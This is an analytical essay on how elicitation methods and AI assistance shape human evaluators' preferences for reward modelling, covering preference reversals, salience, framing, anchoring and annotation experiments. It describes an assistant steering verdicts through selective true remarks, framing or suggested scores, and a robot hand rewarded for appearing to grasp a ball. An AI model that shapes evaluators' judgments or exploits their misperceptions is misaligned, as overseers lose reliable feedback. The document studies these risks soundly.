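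Programme X prevents 70 more deaths than Programme Y and costs 43 million dollars more, or about 614,000 dollars for each additional death prevented. Among people who chose between the programmes, 67 per cent accepted that price, compared with 4 per cent of those who filled in a missing figure. In a Bradley-Terry model, the first share gives X a lead of about 0.7 points, and the second gives Y a lead of about 3.2. Reward models fitted to the two sets of answers would recommend opposite programmes, even if each learned its data correctly.

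The researchers explained this with the prominence hypothesis, which holds that the more important attribute counts for more in choice than in matching. People who choose can take the option that is better on what matters most, which is easy to do and to justify. Matching requires them to say how much of one attribute is worth how much of another. In a problem about job applicants, the researchers told some participants that competence mattered more than creativity, and told others the reverse. In both cases, the applicant who was better on the more important quality won 65 per cent of the choices but only 38 per cent of the preferences inferred from matching.

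Evaluators of AI outputs do both kinds of task. Picking one of two draft novels is a choice, while deciding that plot should count four times as much as grammar is much closer to matching. The hypothesis predicts that the attribute evaluators consider most important will weigh more heavily in their pairwise choices than in the rubrics they write. If they care most about plot, they might pick a draft with a slightly better plot and much worse grammar, even though it scores lower on their rubric. Developers would then need some other basis for deciding which result was closer to what the user wanted.

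None of this proves that people lack stable values. *Utility Invariance Despite Labile Preferences* (1995) argues that, with suitable models, a person's utilities can remain constant across tasks even when the responses change. On this view, the person always cares to the same degree about money and risk, or lives and cost, but combines these values by a different rule in each task. Tversky and Simonson's formula has the same structure, with a stable value $v(x)$ and a term for the context. A reversal shows that at least one procedure does not report an existing ranking. Recovering the stable values, if they exist, requires a correct model of how the procedure distorts them, which the Bradley-Terry model does not include.

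### Can markets remove the effect?

Economists had good reason to doubt the experiments, since their theories assume that preferences are complete and transitive. In 1979, David Grether and Charles Plott published a study that was, as Slovic quotes them, "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They worked from 13 criticisms and possible flaws, including that the experimenters were psychologists, which might have made participants behave oddly. They had economists run the sessions, allowed participants to say they were indifferent, checked whether the word "sell" made people bargain out of habit, and let one group play for real money.

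The reversals remained when participants played for money. These participants contradicted 70 per cent of their choices of H when they later stated prices, compared with 56 per cent for those on a fixed fee. Grether and Plott concluded that incentives had made the effect stronger. Braga shows that this conclusion depends on the denominator. Incentives also made people choose H less often, so as a share of all responses the usual reversals fell slightly, from 29.0 to 26.4 per cent, while reversals in the opposite direction rose from 5.7 to 8.4 per cent. Counting reversals as a share of choices makes most sense if choices express the real preference and the error lies in the prices, which was one of the points the two sides disputed.

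Glenn Harrison objected in 1994 that inconsistent answers in these experiments cost participants only about 0.6 cents per decision. Braga replies that this could be a serious underestimate, because the full cost depends on the bet's true value to the participant, which nobody can observe. Harrison also found that reversals of both kinds fell to 10 per cent of choices when H was worth a dollar more than L on average, compared with 45 per cent when the two bets were worth nearly the same. Braga points out that this is hardly surprising, since a dollar was between 26 and 79 per cent of the average value of the L bets. Still, whoever is right about the cost, the result shows that the method of asking matters most when the two options are nearly equal in value.

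Other economists found that reversals could disappear in markets. Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, made participants with inconsistent answers go through the losing cycle of trades. Participants soon learned to give answers that nobody could exploit, and they did the same with new bets. Cox and Grether (1996), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, used repeated auctions with immediate feedback. Reversals appeared in the first round, with or without financial incentives. After five repetitions, participants' bids generally agreed with their choices, and reversals no longer ran mainly in one direction. When individuals priced the same bets outside an auction, their first-round results were similar to the auction's, but their fifth-round results were not.

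Plott's *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996) gave these results a general interpretation, the discovered preference hypothesis. As Sugden summarises it in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (2024), each person has coherent preferences that their decisions do not necessarily reveal. People facing an unfamiliar task are open to various biases, but with enough incentive and experience they arrive at "considered choices" that reflect their stable underlying preferences. Braga and Starmer's *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis* (2005) explores what follows for surveys if anomalies are errors in stating preferences and so leave the standard theory intact. Under the hypothesis, an evaluator's early verdict may misrepresent their own preference, but practice under suitable conditions would correct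 it.

Daniel Kahneman objected that Plott assumed that rationality was hidden whenever behaviour did not show it, and used psychology only to explain the deviations. Kahneman compared this with a theory of vision that explained illusions and took accurate sight for granted. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur as a cue for distance, and the same cue helps them judge distances correctly on a clear day. By analogy, consistent choices need an explanation as much as reversals do, and the explanation may be a shared habit of judgement rather than a preference people have discovered.

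Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) test the hypothesis more directly, with experiments, in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*. They first argue that people in a market have a reason to correct an error only when it leads to a loss. Suppose a woman bids 5 pounds for a bet that is worth 3 pounds to her. If the market price is 4 pounds, she buys at a loss and has a reason to bid less next time. If the price is 2 pounds, she still gains from the purchase, and if it is 6 pounds she buys nothing, so in both cases she has no reason to change her bid.

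They also found a weakness in the earlier auctions. When people are unsure what a bet is worth to them, they may move their asking prices towards the last market price, an effect known as shaping. Cox and Grether's auctions set the market price near the lowest asking prices, so shaping would lower asking prices. It would probably lower the price of L most, because a wide range of sums seems reasonable for a long shot. Reversals would then decline even if people had learned nothing about their own preferences. Cox and Grether's participants did follow earlier market prices.

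Loomes and colleagues therefore used the median price, which favours neither high nor low bids. They ran six rounds with 175 students, who chose between the two bets only after all the auctions. In the first round of selling prices, 49 students priced L higher but later chose H, and 10 did the opposite. By the sixth round the figures were 42 and 19, so the imbalance had shrunk but total contradictions had risen from 59 to 61. With buying prices, the figures hardly changed, from 39 and 10 to 41 and 12. Another well-known anomaly, the gap between what people would pay for a bet and what they would accept for it, did shrink with experience, so participants learned something from the market, but they did not learn to rank H and L consistently.

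*Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones* (Braga, Humphrey and Starmer, 2009) reports a result that is even harder to reconcile with Plott's view. Moderate market exposure removed the usual reversal, but further exposure produced the opposite one. The study found little sign that people followed earlier prices, but strong evidence that they lowered their bids after bad outcomes. Someone discovering a stable preference should stop adjusting on reaching it, but these participants kept adjusting past the point of consistency, as they might if they were only reacting to recent losses.

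In emails to Sugden in 2015, Kahneman argued that people who answer two versions of a question inconsistently sometimes know which answer is more their own. In one informal study, people said whether they would buy a theatre ticket after losing a first ticket, and whether they would buy one after losing the same sum in cash. Those asked about the lost ticket first often refused to buy another, then changed their minds when asked about the cash. Those asked about the cash first kept to their decision to buy. With a pair of questions about lives saved and lives lost, however, people who saw the contradiction were "dumbfounded" and could not say which answer was right. Sugden doubted that people think much in terms of a true self, or judge consistently which circumstances bring it out.

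### The evaluator's position

In Loomes and colleagues' account, market discipline requires repetition, feedback and errors that leave the person who makes them worse off. Paid annotators get repetition, since they judge many pairs of answers, but feedback is harder to provide. Loomes and colleagues saw no point in repeating the choice between the two bets, because it leads to no consumption and so gives participants no new information. Likewise, an annotator who marks answer A as better than answer B only records a preference and learns nothing new from doing so. Developers can tell annotators whether they judged a fact correctly, but a matter of taste may have no correct answer to report.

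A trader who misjudges what a bet is worth to them loses their own money, but an annotator who prefers the wrong draft of a fantasy novel does not have to read it. If a project paid less to annotators who disagreed with a guideline or with the majority, their verdicts would probably become more consistent, but they would be learning the standard of the guideline or the majority. In Chu and Chu's study, people similarly learned from losing trades to avoid contradictions, but not which of two contradictory answers had been mistaken.

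*Preference Discovery* uses Braga and Starmer's distinction between institutional learning, which is learning about objective circumstances such as how an auction works, and value learning, which is learning about one's own tastes. The distinction also applies to annotation. Annotators who compare hundreds of pairs will learn how to use the rating scale and how the guideline treats awkward cases, which is institutional learning. Value learning requires experience of the items themselves, and annotators who work from summaries get little of that experience.

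Users are better placed in some ways, because they live with the result. A programmer who accepts faulty code may see it fail the same afternoon, spend time fixing it, and meet similar code the next day. The reader who asked for a fantasy novel finds out whether they enjoy draft B only after many hours of reading, and may never open draft A to compare. By then, their choice may already be in the training data.

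## How assistance can change a verdict

The reader who asked for a fantasy novel may not know for weeks whether they enjoy it, so they have to choose a draft based on what they believe about each one and how much its qualities matter to them. An assistant can change either. Correcting a belief can leave the reader's preferences as they were, but if the assistant changes how much a quality matters to them, the verdict may depend as much on the assistant as on the reader.

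### A verdict as a weighted sum

A simple model keeps beliefs and wants apart. Suppose an evaluator judges an output *x* by scoring each of its features and adding up the scores, with some features counting for more than others:

$$V(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, e_k(x)$$

Here $e_k(x)$ is the evaluator's estimate of how good *x* is on feature *k*, $w_k$ is the weight of that feature, and *K* is the number of features they consider. The evaluator picks the output with the higher total. Few people do this sum consciously, but in this model an assistant can change the estimates, the weights, the list of features, or the number the evaluator starts from.

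Suppose a reader scores draft X at 8 for plot and 5 for prose, scores draft Y at 5 for plot and 7 for prose, and cares equally about both. Without help, the reader prefers X by 13 to 12. Any of four kinds of help can reverse this preference.

| What the assistant does | Total for X | Total for Y | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 + 5 = 13 | 5 + 7 = 12 | X |
| Finds a hole in X's plot | 6 + 5 = 11 | 5 + 7 = 12 | Y |
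| Makes true remarks about prose only | 0.6 × 8 + 5 = 9.8 | 0.6 × 5 + 7 = 10 | Y |
| Splits prose into style and dialogue | 8 + 5 + 5 = 18 | 5 + 7 + 7 = 19 | Y |
| Suggests overall scores of 11 for X and 14 for Y | 0.7 × 13 + 0.3 × 11 = 12.4 | 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 14 = 12.6 | Y |

When the assistant finds the plot hole, the reader lowers X's plot score from 8 to 6. The remarks about prose don't change any scores, but they draw attention away from plot, reducing its weight to 0.6 of what it was. X leads by three points on plot and trails by two on prose, so any factor below two-thirds would reverse the verdict. Splitting prose into two criteria makes the reader count it twice. The suggested scores move the reader's own totals part of the way towards them.

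The training data will contain the label "Y is better than X" in all four cases. Collecting more verdicts does not solve the problem. If the totals are used as scores in the Bradley-Terry model, the plot hole gives Y a one-point lead, so Y wins 73 per cent of the time. Remarks about prose that cut the weight of plot to a third would give Y the same lead and win rate.

Finding the plot hole is the help that most clearly serves a preference the reader already held. The reader still weighs plot and prose equally and reaches a new verdict because the estimates have been corrected, much as the programmer did when the assistant pointed out the bug. But even this help can mislead. Suppose Y has an equally bad hole that the assistant never looked for. Had the reader known about both, Y's plot score would have fallen from 5 to 3 and X would have won by 11 to 10, so the one true report moved the reader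 away from the verdict their own standard supports.

Some estimates depend on judgment as well as fact. Anyone can check that a character dies in chapter four and reappears without explanation in chapter nine, but how much this lowers the plot score is up to the reader. An assistant that calls the plot hole fatal may lead the reader to take four points off X's score, where a neutral description would have led them to take off two.

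### What draws attention

The economists Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer have worked out a theory of how weights shift. As Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2022), in *Salience*, explain in a review of the subject, a salient thing attracts attention whether or not it matters to the person's goal, as a red jacket does among black tuxedos. Their model starts from a weighted sum in which each weight suits the person's goals, and then lets attention distort the weights. In the notation used above,

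$$\hat V(x) = \sum_k m_k\, w_k\, e_k(x), \qquad \sigma_k = \frac{|e_k(x) - \bar e_k|}{|e_k(x) + \bar e_k|}$$

where $\bar e_k$ is the average of feature *k* across the options, $\sigma_k$ is its salience, and the multiplier $m_k$ grows with $\sigma_k$. A feature is therefore salient when it is far from the average, and a given gap stands out more when the numbers are small. A $100 difference in price is more noticeable at $400 than at $1,000.

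The theory explains some familiar oddities. When people in experiments choose between a good toaster for $20 and a slightly better one for $30, most buy the cheaper one because the difference in price stands out. When a $50 toaster that is slightly better still is added, people switch to the $30 one because its price no longer looks high.

In this part of the theory, salience comes from contrast among the options, without anyone commenting on them. *Salience and Consumer Choice*, by Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, defines a salient attribute as the one furthest from its average level in the choice set, and their *Salience Theory of Choice Under Risk* applies the same approach to lottery payoffs. For the two novels, the averages are 6.5 for plot and 6 for prose. X's salience is 0.10 for plot and 0.09 for prose, and Y's is 0.13 and 0.08. Plot is more salient for both novels, so contrast alone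 would increase X's lead. Using the theory to explain how an assistant's remarks about prose could turn the reader towards Y therefore extends it.

The extension is fairly short because the 2022 review adds two other sources of salience. One is surprise, a gap between what people see and what they remember as normal, and the other is prominence, which covers whatever is on display or easily comes to mind. An assistant's remark makes prose prominent. In one version of the model, the less salient feature's weight is multiplied by a constant factor below 1, and both weights are then rescaled to keep their sum the same. If the factor is 0.6 and prose is the salient feature, plot's multiplier is 0.75 and prose's is 1.25. Y then wins by 12.5 to 12.25, the same result as in the table apart from the scale.

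Prominence matters even more to an evaluator who reads only the assistant's report. Bordalo and colleagues divide features into a visible set *P* and a hidden set *I*:

$$\hat V = \sum_{k \in P} m_k w_k a_k + \sum_{k \in I} r_k\, \tilde m_k\, w_k\, a_k^n$$

Here $a_k$ is the value of a visible feature and $r_k$ is the probability that a hidden feature comes to mind. If it does, the person cannot see its real value and fills in $a_k^n$, the value they remember as normal. If the report on the two drafts covers only prose, the reader either forgets about plot or assumes that both drafts have the plot of an ordinary fantasy novel. Either way, X's three-point advantage in plot disappears, and Y wins on prose.

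Evidence for these effects comes from real purchases as well as laboratory studies. Among the field studies that Bordalo and colleagues review, one found that catalogue orders for winter clothing jump on very cold days, and that buyers are more likely to return items ordered on those days. Another found that people buy more health insurance when the air is badly polluted, and that many cancel once it clears. The returns and cancellations matter here because they show the same people reversing their first verdict after the conditions that influenced it had passed. In a laboratory study of gambles, Pachur and colleagues (2018) controlled how long gains and losses stayed on view, and found that attention to losses made people more averse to them.

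These effects can occur even when everything said is true. Bordalo and colleagues describe a salesman who truthfully tells a customer that a phone can break and then sells overpriced insurance against it. They also consider shoppers who have forgotten that a product carries a $4 sales tax. If a reminder only restores the forgotten fact, the shopper adds $4 to the price and decides better. But a shopper whose attention is also drawn by surprise may give the price too much weight and turn down something worth buying. Bordalo and colleagues suggest telling the two cases apart by leaving the reminder in place. If people are overreacting, its effect should be strong at first and weaken once the reminder becomes normal.

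A change in weights can sometimes serve a preference already held, because attention may have distorted the weights before the assistant spoke. Suppose our reader normally cares equally about plot and prose but, having just finished a thriller with a ridiculous ending, counts prose at only 0.6. If Y's prose now deserves 8.5 instead of 7, the reader would choose X by 11 to 10.1. Remarks about prose that restored the usual balance would lead them to choose Y by 13.5 to 13, which is closer to what they want. But this argument depends on the reader having a usual balance before the assistant said anything. A reader who has never had to decide how much prose counts against plot has no balance to restore, so the remarks help to set the weights.

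### Describing the same facts differently

An assistant can also redirect attention by how it words a single fact. Tversky and Kahneman gave the standard demonstration in *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981). Participants imagined a disease that would probably kill 600 people and chose between two programmes. Programme A would save 200 people for certain. Programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Other participants read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. They were told that 400 people would die under A, while B had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. According to the blog Data Colada, 72 per cent of those who read about lives saved chose A, against 22 per cent of those who read about deaths.

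Bordalo and colleagues explain this by which outcome stands out. People do not convert lives saved into deaths, or the reverse. The possibility that nobody is saved therefore stands out to people who read about lives saved and makes the gamble frightening, while the possibility that nobody dies stands out to people who read about deaths and makes it attractive.

The psychologist David Mandel objected that the wording was inexact because "200 people will be saved" could mean that at least 200 will be. In *Exactly*, Joe and Leif (2013) repeated the experiment with precise wording and still found the effect. BITSS's *A replication example* describes a larger replication effort in which Richard Klein and 34 colleagues tested 13 published effects in 36 laboratories across 11 countries. The effect of gain and loss framing was among those that appeared again, though it was smaller than in 1981.

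An assistant can report that a draft novel resolves eight of its ten plot lines or that it leaves two of the ten open, and its choice frames the novel for the reader. Each sentence implies the other, so it is hard to see how either one alone could reveal a preference that the other would hide. Showing both would not always settle the matter, since a similar contrast between lives saved and lives lost left the people in Kahneman's informal study dumbfounded.

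### Deciding what counts

In the fourth row of the table, the assistant only supplies a list of headings and doesn't comment on either draft. If it splits prose into style and dialogue, and the reader gives each the score they would have given to prose, Y wins by 19 to 18. If it splits plot into pacing and ending instead, X wins by 21 to 17. A careful reader would halve the weights of the two new headings, but could do so only if they already knew how much plot and prose should count in total. This matters for recursive reward modeling, where AI systems may propose how to divide up the evaluation.

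A longer list can also help the reader. Some readers would never knowingly choose a book with a long torture scene. If such a reader is comparing two drafts on plot and prose, and the assistant adds that one of them contains a long torture scene, the reader will reject that draft. The assistant has pointed out something the reader would have considered anyway had they known to look for it. Adding a criterion such as thematic unity does much less to reveal a preference if the reader has never thought about it and accepts it because it sounds like something a good novel should have.

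Sometimes people care about a feature but cannot tell whether a given amount of it is good. The psychologist Christopher Hsee called this a problem of evaluability. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) summarises an experiment in which one political candidate would bring 1,000 jobs to a district and another would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drink-driving. People who judged the candidates separately rated the first more favourably, while people who saw them side by side preferred the second. Hsee, Loewenstein, Blount and Bazerman (1999) explain such reversals by supposing that some attributes have no well-established standard. Most people already have a view about drink-driving, but few know whether 1,000 jobs is a lot without another figure to compare it with.

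An assistant can tell an evaluator how a draft compares with other novels, and this often serves a preference the evaluator already holds. A voter who cares about employment and learns that 1,000 jobs is few has not changed their values. But comparison also gives weight to differences that a person would otherwise never notice. Evaluators of AI outputs usually see two answers together, while the user gets only one. If novel Y's sentences are slightly more varied than novel X's, a side-by-side report will make that count for something, though someone reading only X might never have missed the variety. The side-by-side verdict uses more information, but it may be a worse guide to which novel the reader would enjoy.

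People weigh different considerations when they have to explain their judgments. In the 1991 article *Thinking Too Much*, the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste and rate five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. Before rating the jams, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.11 with the experts', compared with 0.55 for the other students. Wilson and Schooler argue that people who look for reasons seize on those that are easy to put into words and then adjust their liking to fit.

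The experts' ranking is a debatable standard, since a student may enjoy a jam that experts dislike. But the result is a reason for caution in any project that asks evaluators to justify each verdict or gives them a ready-made justification. A loose plot line is easier to name than the quality of a narrator's voice, though the voice may be what keeps the reader going. Asking for reasons should do the least harm when people have already put their standard into words, as with the clients who knew what they wanted from their contract.

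### Where a judgement starts

The remaining way to change a verdict is to give the evaluator a number to start from. Psychologists call this number an anchor, and the tendency of later estimates to move toward it anchoring. In Ariely and colleagues' first experiment, 55 business students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology looked at six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard, with an average retail price of about $70. Each student wrote down whether they would buy each product for a number of dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay for it. Either answer could determine whether the student bought the product, because a random device picked which one to use.

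Students whose numbers were in the highest fifth offered $56 for the keyboard on average, and those in the lowest fifth offered $16. The digits affected offers for every product. Yet more than 95 per cent of the students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball, and the better wine more than the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues call this pattern coherent arbitrariness. They suggest that people have a range of acceptable prices instead of one exact price, and that when an offer falls within the range, people decide somehow and the decision becomes a precedent for the next one. A student who has agreed to pay $25 for the ordinary wine can hardly refuse to pay $25 for the better one.

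In another experiment, 132 people heard an unpleasant 30-second noise through headphones. The experimenters asked some of them whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, asked others about 50 cents, and did not mention a price to the rest. Everyone then stated, nine times, how much they would have to earn to listen to noises of various lengths. On average, those asked about 50 cents wanted 60 cents, those asked about 10 cents wanted 40, and those given no price wanted 44. Everyone had already heard the noise, so unfamiliarity with it cannot explain the gap, and Ariely and colleagues report that experience did not reduce the influence of the suggested price.

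Later researchers found weaker effects in experiments like the one with the keyboard. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis tried the same manipulation on common goods and found "very weak anchoring effects" (quoted in Collins, *Replicating anchoring effects*). Maniadis and coauthors then combined 53 studies of how anchors affect the prices people state. They found a moderate effect overall, smaller than in the early studies, and a larger one when the anchor was not random. For *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, Schley and Weingarten collected 2,601 results on all kinds of anchoring. The average effect was large (about 0.8 standard deviations) and stayed large after they corrected for publication bias, but it shrank or vanished when the anchors were random numbers. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 participants, also found smaller effects for anchors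 that carried less information about the answer.

So social security numbers probably move people much less than the 2003 figures imply. This is little comfort where AI systems suggest scores, because a suggested score is neither random nor obviously irrelevant, which is the condition under which anchors work best. It also makes the effect harder to classify. In the last row of the table, the reader's final score for each draft is

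$$(1-\alpha)\,V(x) + \alpha\, s(x)$$

where $s(x)$ is the assistant's score and $\alpha$, here 0.3, is how far the reader moves towards it. Someone who treated the assistant as a well-informed colleague might use the same formula deliberately. If the score predicts whether a program will crash, giving it some weight is sensible, and the verdict then serves the programmer's existing wish for code that runs. If the score expresses how good a novel is, the reader who moves towards it is taking over part of the assistant's standard. The verdict would reveal the reader's own preference only if the assistant had a good idea of the reader's taste and the reader had reason to think so.

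Training on comparisons gives some protection against anchoring. An anchor that raises a person's scores for both drafts by the same amount doesn't change which one they choose, just as it didn't change the order of keyboard and trackball. Comparisons don't give this protection against a suggested label, because the label favours one answer over the other. Suggested labels were among the kinds of help that Jain and colleagues' participants relied on too much.

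The more lasting danger may be that the assistant's suggestion sets a precedent. Suppose a reader has no settled view of how prose compares with plot, and accepts the assistant's suggestion that Y, which has the better prose, beats X, which has the better plot. On Ariely and colleagues' account, the reader's next verdict will tend to agree with that one. After fifty comparisons the reader may be very consistent, and a reward model fitted to their verdicts will predict new ones well. That consistency would show that the reader had followed their first choice, but they might have favoured plot just as consistently if the assistant had first suggested X.

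### Modelling what evaluators believe

Two research teams have recently tried to model an evaluator's beliefs separately from what the evaluator wants. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, begin with mistaken feedback from an early experiment. People watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes rewarded the hand when it only hovered in front of the ball, because from the camera's angle it seemed to be holding it. If developers knew that these people believed the hand had grasped the ball, they could treat the feedback as praise for grasping.

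Lang and Forré's formal version closely resembles the weighted sum above. Let $t_k(x)$ be how strongly feature *k* is really present in an output and $e_k(x)$ how strongly the evaluator believes it is. Then

$$\text{feedback on } x = \sum_k w_k\, e_k(x), \qquad \text{true value of } x = \sum_k w_k\, t_k(x)$$

with the same $w_k$, the degree to which the person likes the feature, in both. If developers know the beliefs, they can work backwards from the feedback to the weights and then apply the weights to the facts.

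Lang and Forré illustrate this with a child, Alice, and four stories. They assume that children care about exactly four things: rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. The first three stories each contain one unit of moral lesson, combined with one unit of rule-breaking, of non-linearity and of scariness respectively. Alice rates them −3, 1 and 0. The last story has three units of non-linearity and two of moral lesson, and she rates it 4. Four equations in four unknowns have one solution:

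$$w_{rules} = -2, \quad w_{nonlinear} = 2, \quad w_{scary} = 1, \quad w_{moral} = -1$$

Alice likes non-linear and scary stories and dislikes rule-breaking and morals. Developers can now predict her rating of any story whose features they know.

The method fails when an evaluator never notices a feature. In another of their examples, a programmer reviews four pieces of code and misses a security vulnerability in one of them. Since the believed strength of the vulnerability is zero every time, its weight drops out of all the equations, and the feedback is compatible with the programmer wanting vulnerabilities. If the programmer spots a vulnerability in a fifth piece of code, the weight can have only one value. The programmer can still miss the first vulnerability, as long as developers know that they missed it. In general, the method works if the evaluator's beliefs across all the examples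 cover every combination of features that can occur. An assistant that points out one vulnerability could therefore help developers learn what the programmer wants without correcting every mistake.

It is difficult to find out what evaluators believe. Lang and Forré suggest getting these beliefs from a capable AI model, for instance by prompting it to think like a typical human evaluator, but they describe the idea as preliminary. Their work is theoretical and includes no experiment with people.

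*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) studies beliefs about what an AI system can do. Suppose a self-driving car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver and much worse for one that swerves, so someone who wants a quick and safe journey should choose according to how well they think the car will drive. In simulations, a program moved around a grid with dangerous squares and acted at random up to half the time. Training usually worked best when the labels came from simulated judges who knew how erratic the program was. But when the program acted at random a tenth of the time, labels from judges who expected it to be flawless produced better results.

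In the study with people, one group watched a video of a car driving well, another watched a car drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving. Each pair showed one faster car and one more cautious car. The final analysis covered 46 people in each group and used only answers in which people said they were extremely confident. Those who had seen the crash favoured the cautious clips more than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015), an effect the researchers class as small. Neither group differed significantly from the control group. The result is evidence that what people have just seen of a system can affect their preferences between its outputs, but it does not give a reliable estimate of the size of the effect.

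Dandekar and colleagues interpret the difference as a change in beliefs about the car. They had a language model rate the participants' written comments, and comments from those who had seen the crash were more critical of the car's abilities. But the crash may also have made safety more salient, so that participants temporarily gave it more weight. Similarly, Bordalo and colleagues review a study in which company managers built up cash reserves when a hurricane struck nearby, although the risk to their own firms had not changed, and later let the reserves fall again. Either a change in beliefs about the car or a temporary increase in concern about safety would lead participants to choose the cautious clip.

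Both teams treat what the person wants as fixed and let only the beliefs vary. This works for the plot hole and the missed vulnerability, but it fails when assistance changes the weights. Suppose developers know that our reader rates draft X 8 for plot and 5 for prose, and draft Y 5 for plot and 7 for prose. The reader weighted plot and prose equally at first, but picks Y after the assistant has talked only about prose. Lang and Forré's method would infer weights that make Y's total higher, which means prose matters to this reader more than one and a half times as much as plot. The method would treat those weights as the ones the reader had all along.

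## What experiments with assisted evaluators found

Lang and Forré's method would go wrong there because it uses only the choices the reader made after the assistant's remarks. Experimenters can learn more by randomly assigning some evaluators to judge with help and others to judge the same items alone. If the verdicts differ, the help caused the difference, but it could have done so in several ways. The assistant may have corrected evaluators' mistakes about the output (correction) or supplied part of their standard (construction). Evaluators may also have deferred, recording the assistant's answer without changing their minds about the output or about what matters in it.

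### Labelling what people meant

The most striking shift in verdicts comes from a task with no established correct answers. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, paid 410 people to label quotations from community conversations. The main set came from small-group conversations in New York in 2022 about the pandemic and vaccination. Community workers had drawn up a list of 20 themes, such as "Getting back to normal" and "Mistrust or Skepticism". For each of 200 quotations, five annotators ticked every theme that applied.

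Some annotators worked alone, while others saw the themes GPT-4 suggested for the quotation. The suggestions appeared as a line of text, as the same line with a note that they came from AI, or as highlights on the suggested options. A theme counted as the crowd's label if at least three of the five annotators ticked it. The researchers measured what share of GPT-4's suggestions the crowd also chose, and repeated the count with stricter rules.

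| Annotators who had to agree | Suggestions hidden | Suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of showing the suggestions. Under the three-of-five rule, the crowd chose 65 per cent of the suggestions from Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta.

Majority voting makes these shifts larger than the change in any one annotator. Suppose each annotator independently ticks a suggested theme with probability *p*. The crowd then adopts the theme with probability

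$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} p^k (1-p)^{5-k}$$

which is 41 per cent if *p* is 0.45 and 84 per cent if *p* is 0.70. A rise of 25 points in each person's willingness to tick a suggested theme would therefore be enough to produce a rise of more than 40 points in the crowd's labels. This is only a rough guide, because some themes are more obvious than others. But anyone who trains or tests a model on majority labels gets the amplified shift.

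The annotators do not seem to have accepted suggestions to save time. Unassisted annotators spent 54 seconds on a quotation, while those who saw GPT-4's suggestions spent between 66 and 79 seconds, although they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. Their average rating was 1.24 on a scale from 0 to 2. The assisted annotators also reported understanding the task and the community better than the unassisted annotators did, and felt more confident in their answers.

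The shift changed what a reader would learn from the conversations. The unassisted crowd placed 4 of the 200 quotations under the theme "Basing decisions on data", making it the rarest personal motive for vaccination. The crowd that saw GPT-4's suggestions as text placed 19 there, which tied it with "Getting back to normal" as the second most common motive. A health department might decide to publish more statistics after reading the assisted labels, but probably not after reading the unassisted ones.

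### A model's score against labels it suggested

Researchers also use labels like these to measure how well a model does the task. A common measure is the F1 score, which combines precision *P*, the share of the model's labels that also appear in the standard, with recall *R*, the share of the standard's labels that the model found:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose GPT-4 proposes ten labels, and unassisted annotators settle on eight, four of which match. GPT-4's precision is 0.4, its recall is 0.5, and its F1 is 0.44. If other annotators see the ten labels, accept eight and add two of their own, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.8, although GPT-4's labels are the same.

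Schroeder and colleagues found an effect of nearly this size. Averaged over the themes, GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from an unassisted crowd and 0.79 against labels from a crowd that had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when annotators had seen Llama's suggestions. On a theme about trust and rapport with community organisations, GPT-4's score rose from 0.28 to 0.82. A developer who knew only the higher scores would conclude that the models label the conversations much as people do.

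Reward modelling is open to the same mistake. If one assistant helps annotators produce both the training verdicts and the held-out test verdicts, a reward model that has learned the assistant's leanings will do well on the test. Agreement between annotators, which social scientists often treat as a sign that labels are reliable, would not expose the problem, because five people who have all seen the same suggestion are no longer giving independent opinions. Full agreement on GPT-4's suggestions rose from 8 to 38 per cent when the suggestions appeared as highlights.

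### Did the suggestions teach the task?

These results would fit construction, but Schroeder and colleagues mention that the suggestions may instead have taught newcomers a complicated task. The annotators were working with a list of 20 themes that other people had written, and they may have forgotten a theme or not known how broadly to apply it. A suggestion would then have helped them in the same way the assistant helped the programmer who had missed a bug.

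Some of the figures support this. GPT-4's score on the theme of employers as an outside reason for vaccination rose from 0.50 to 0.91. Judging whether a speaker mentions pressure from an employer takes fairly little interpretation, so the unassisted annotators had probably overlooked some cases, though only eight quotations carried this label. GPT-4 and Llama also agreed with each other (0.62) more than either agreed with the unassisted crowd, as they would if both were applying the list more carefully than the crowd did. If each model scored 0.79 against the correct labels and their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree with each other at about 0.79 × 0.79, or 0.62. The match may be a coincidence, and the two models may share habits from similar training, but the scores are consistent with both assisted crowds having moved towards one correct reading.

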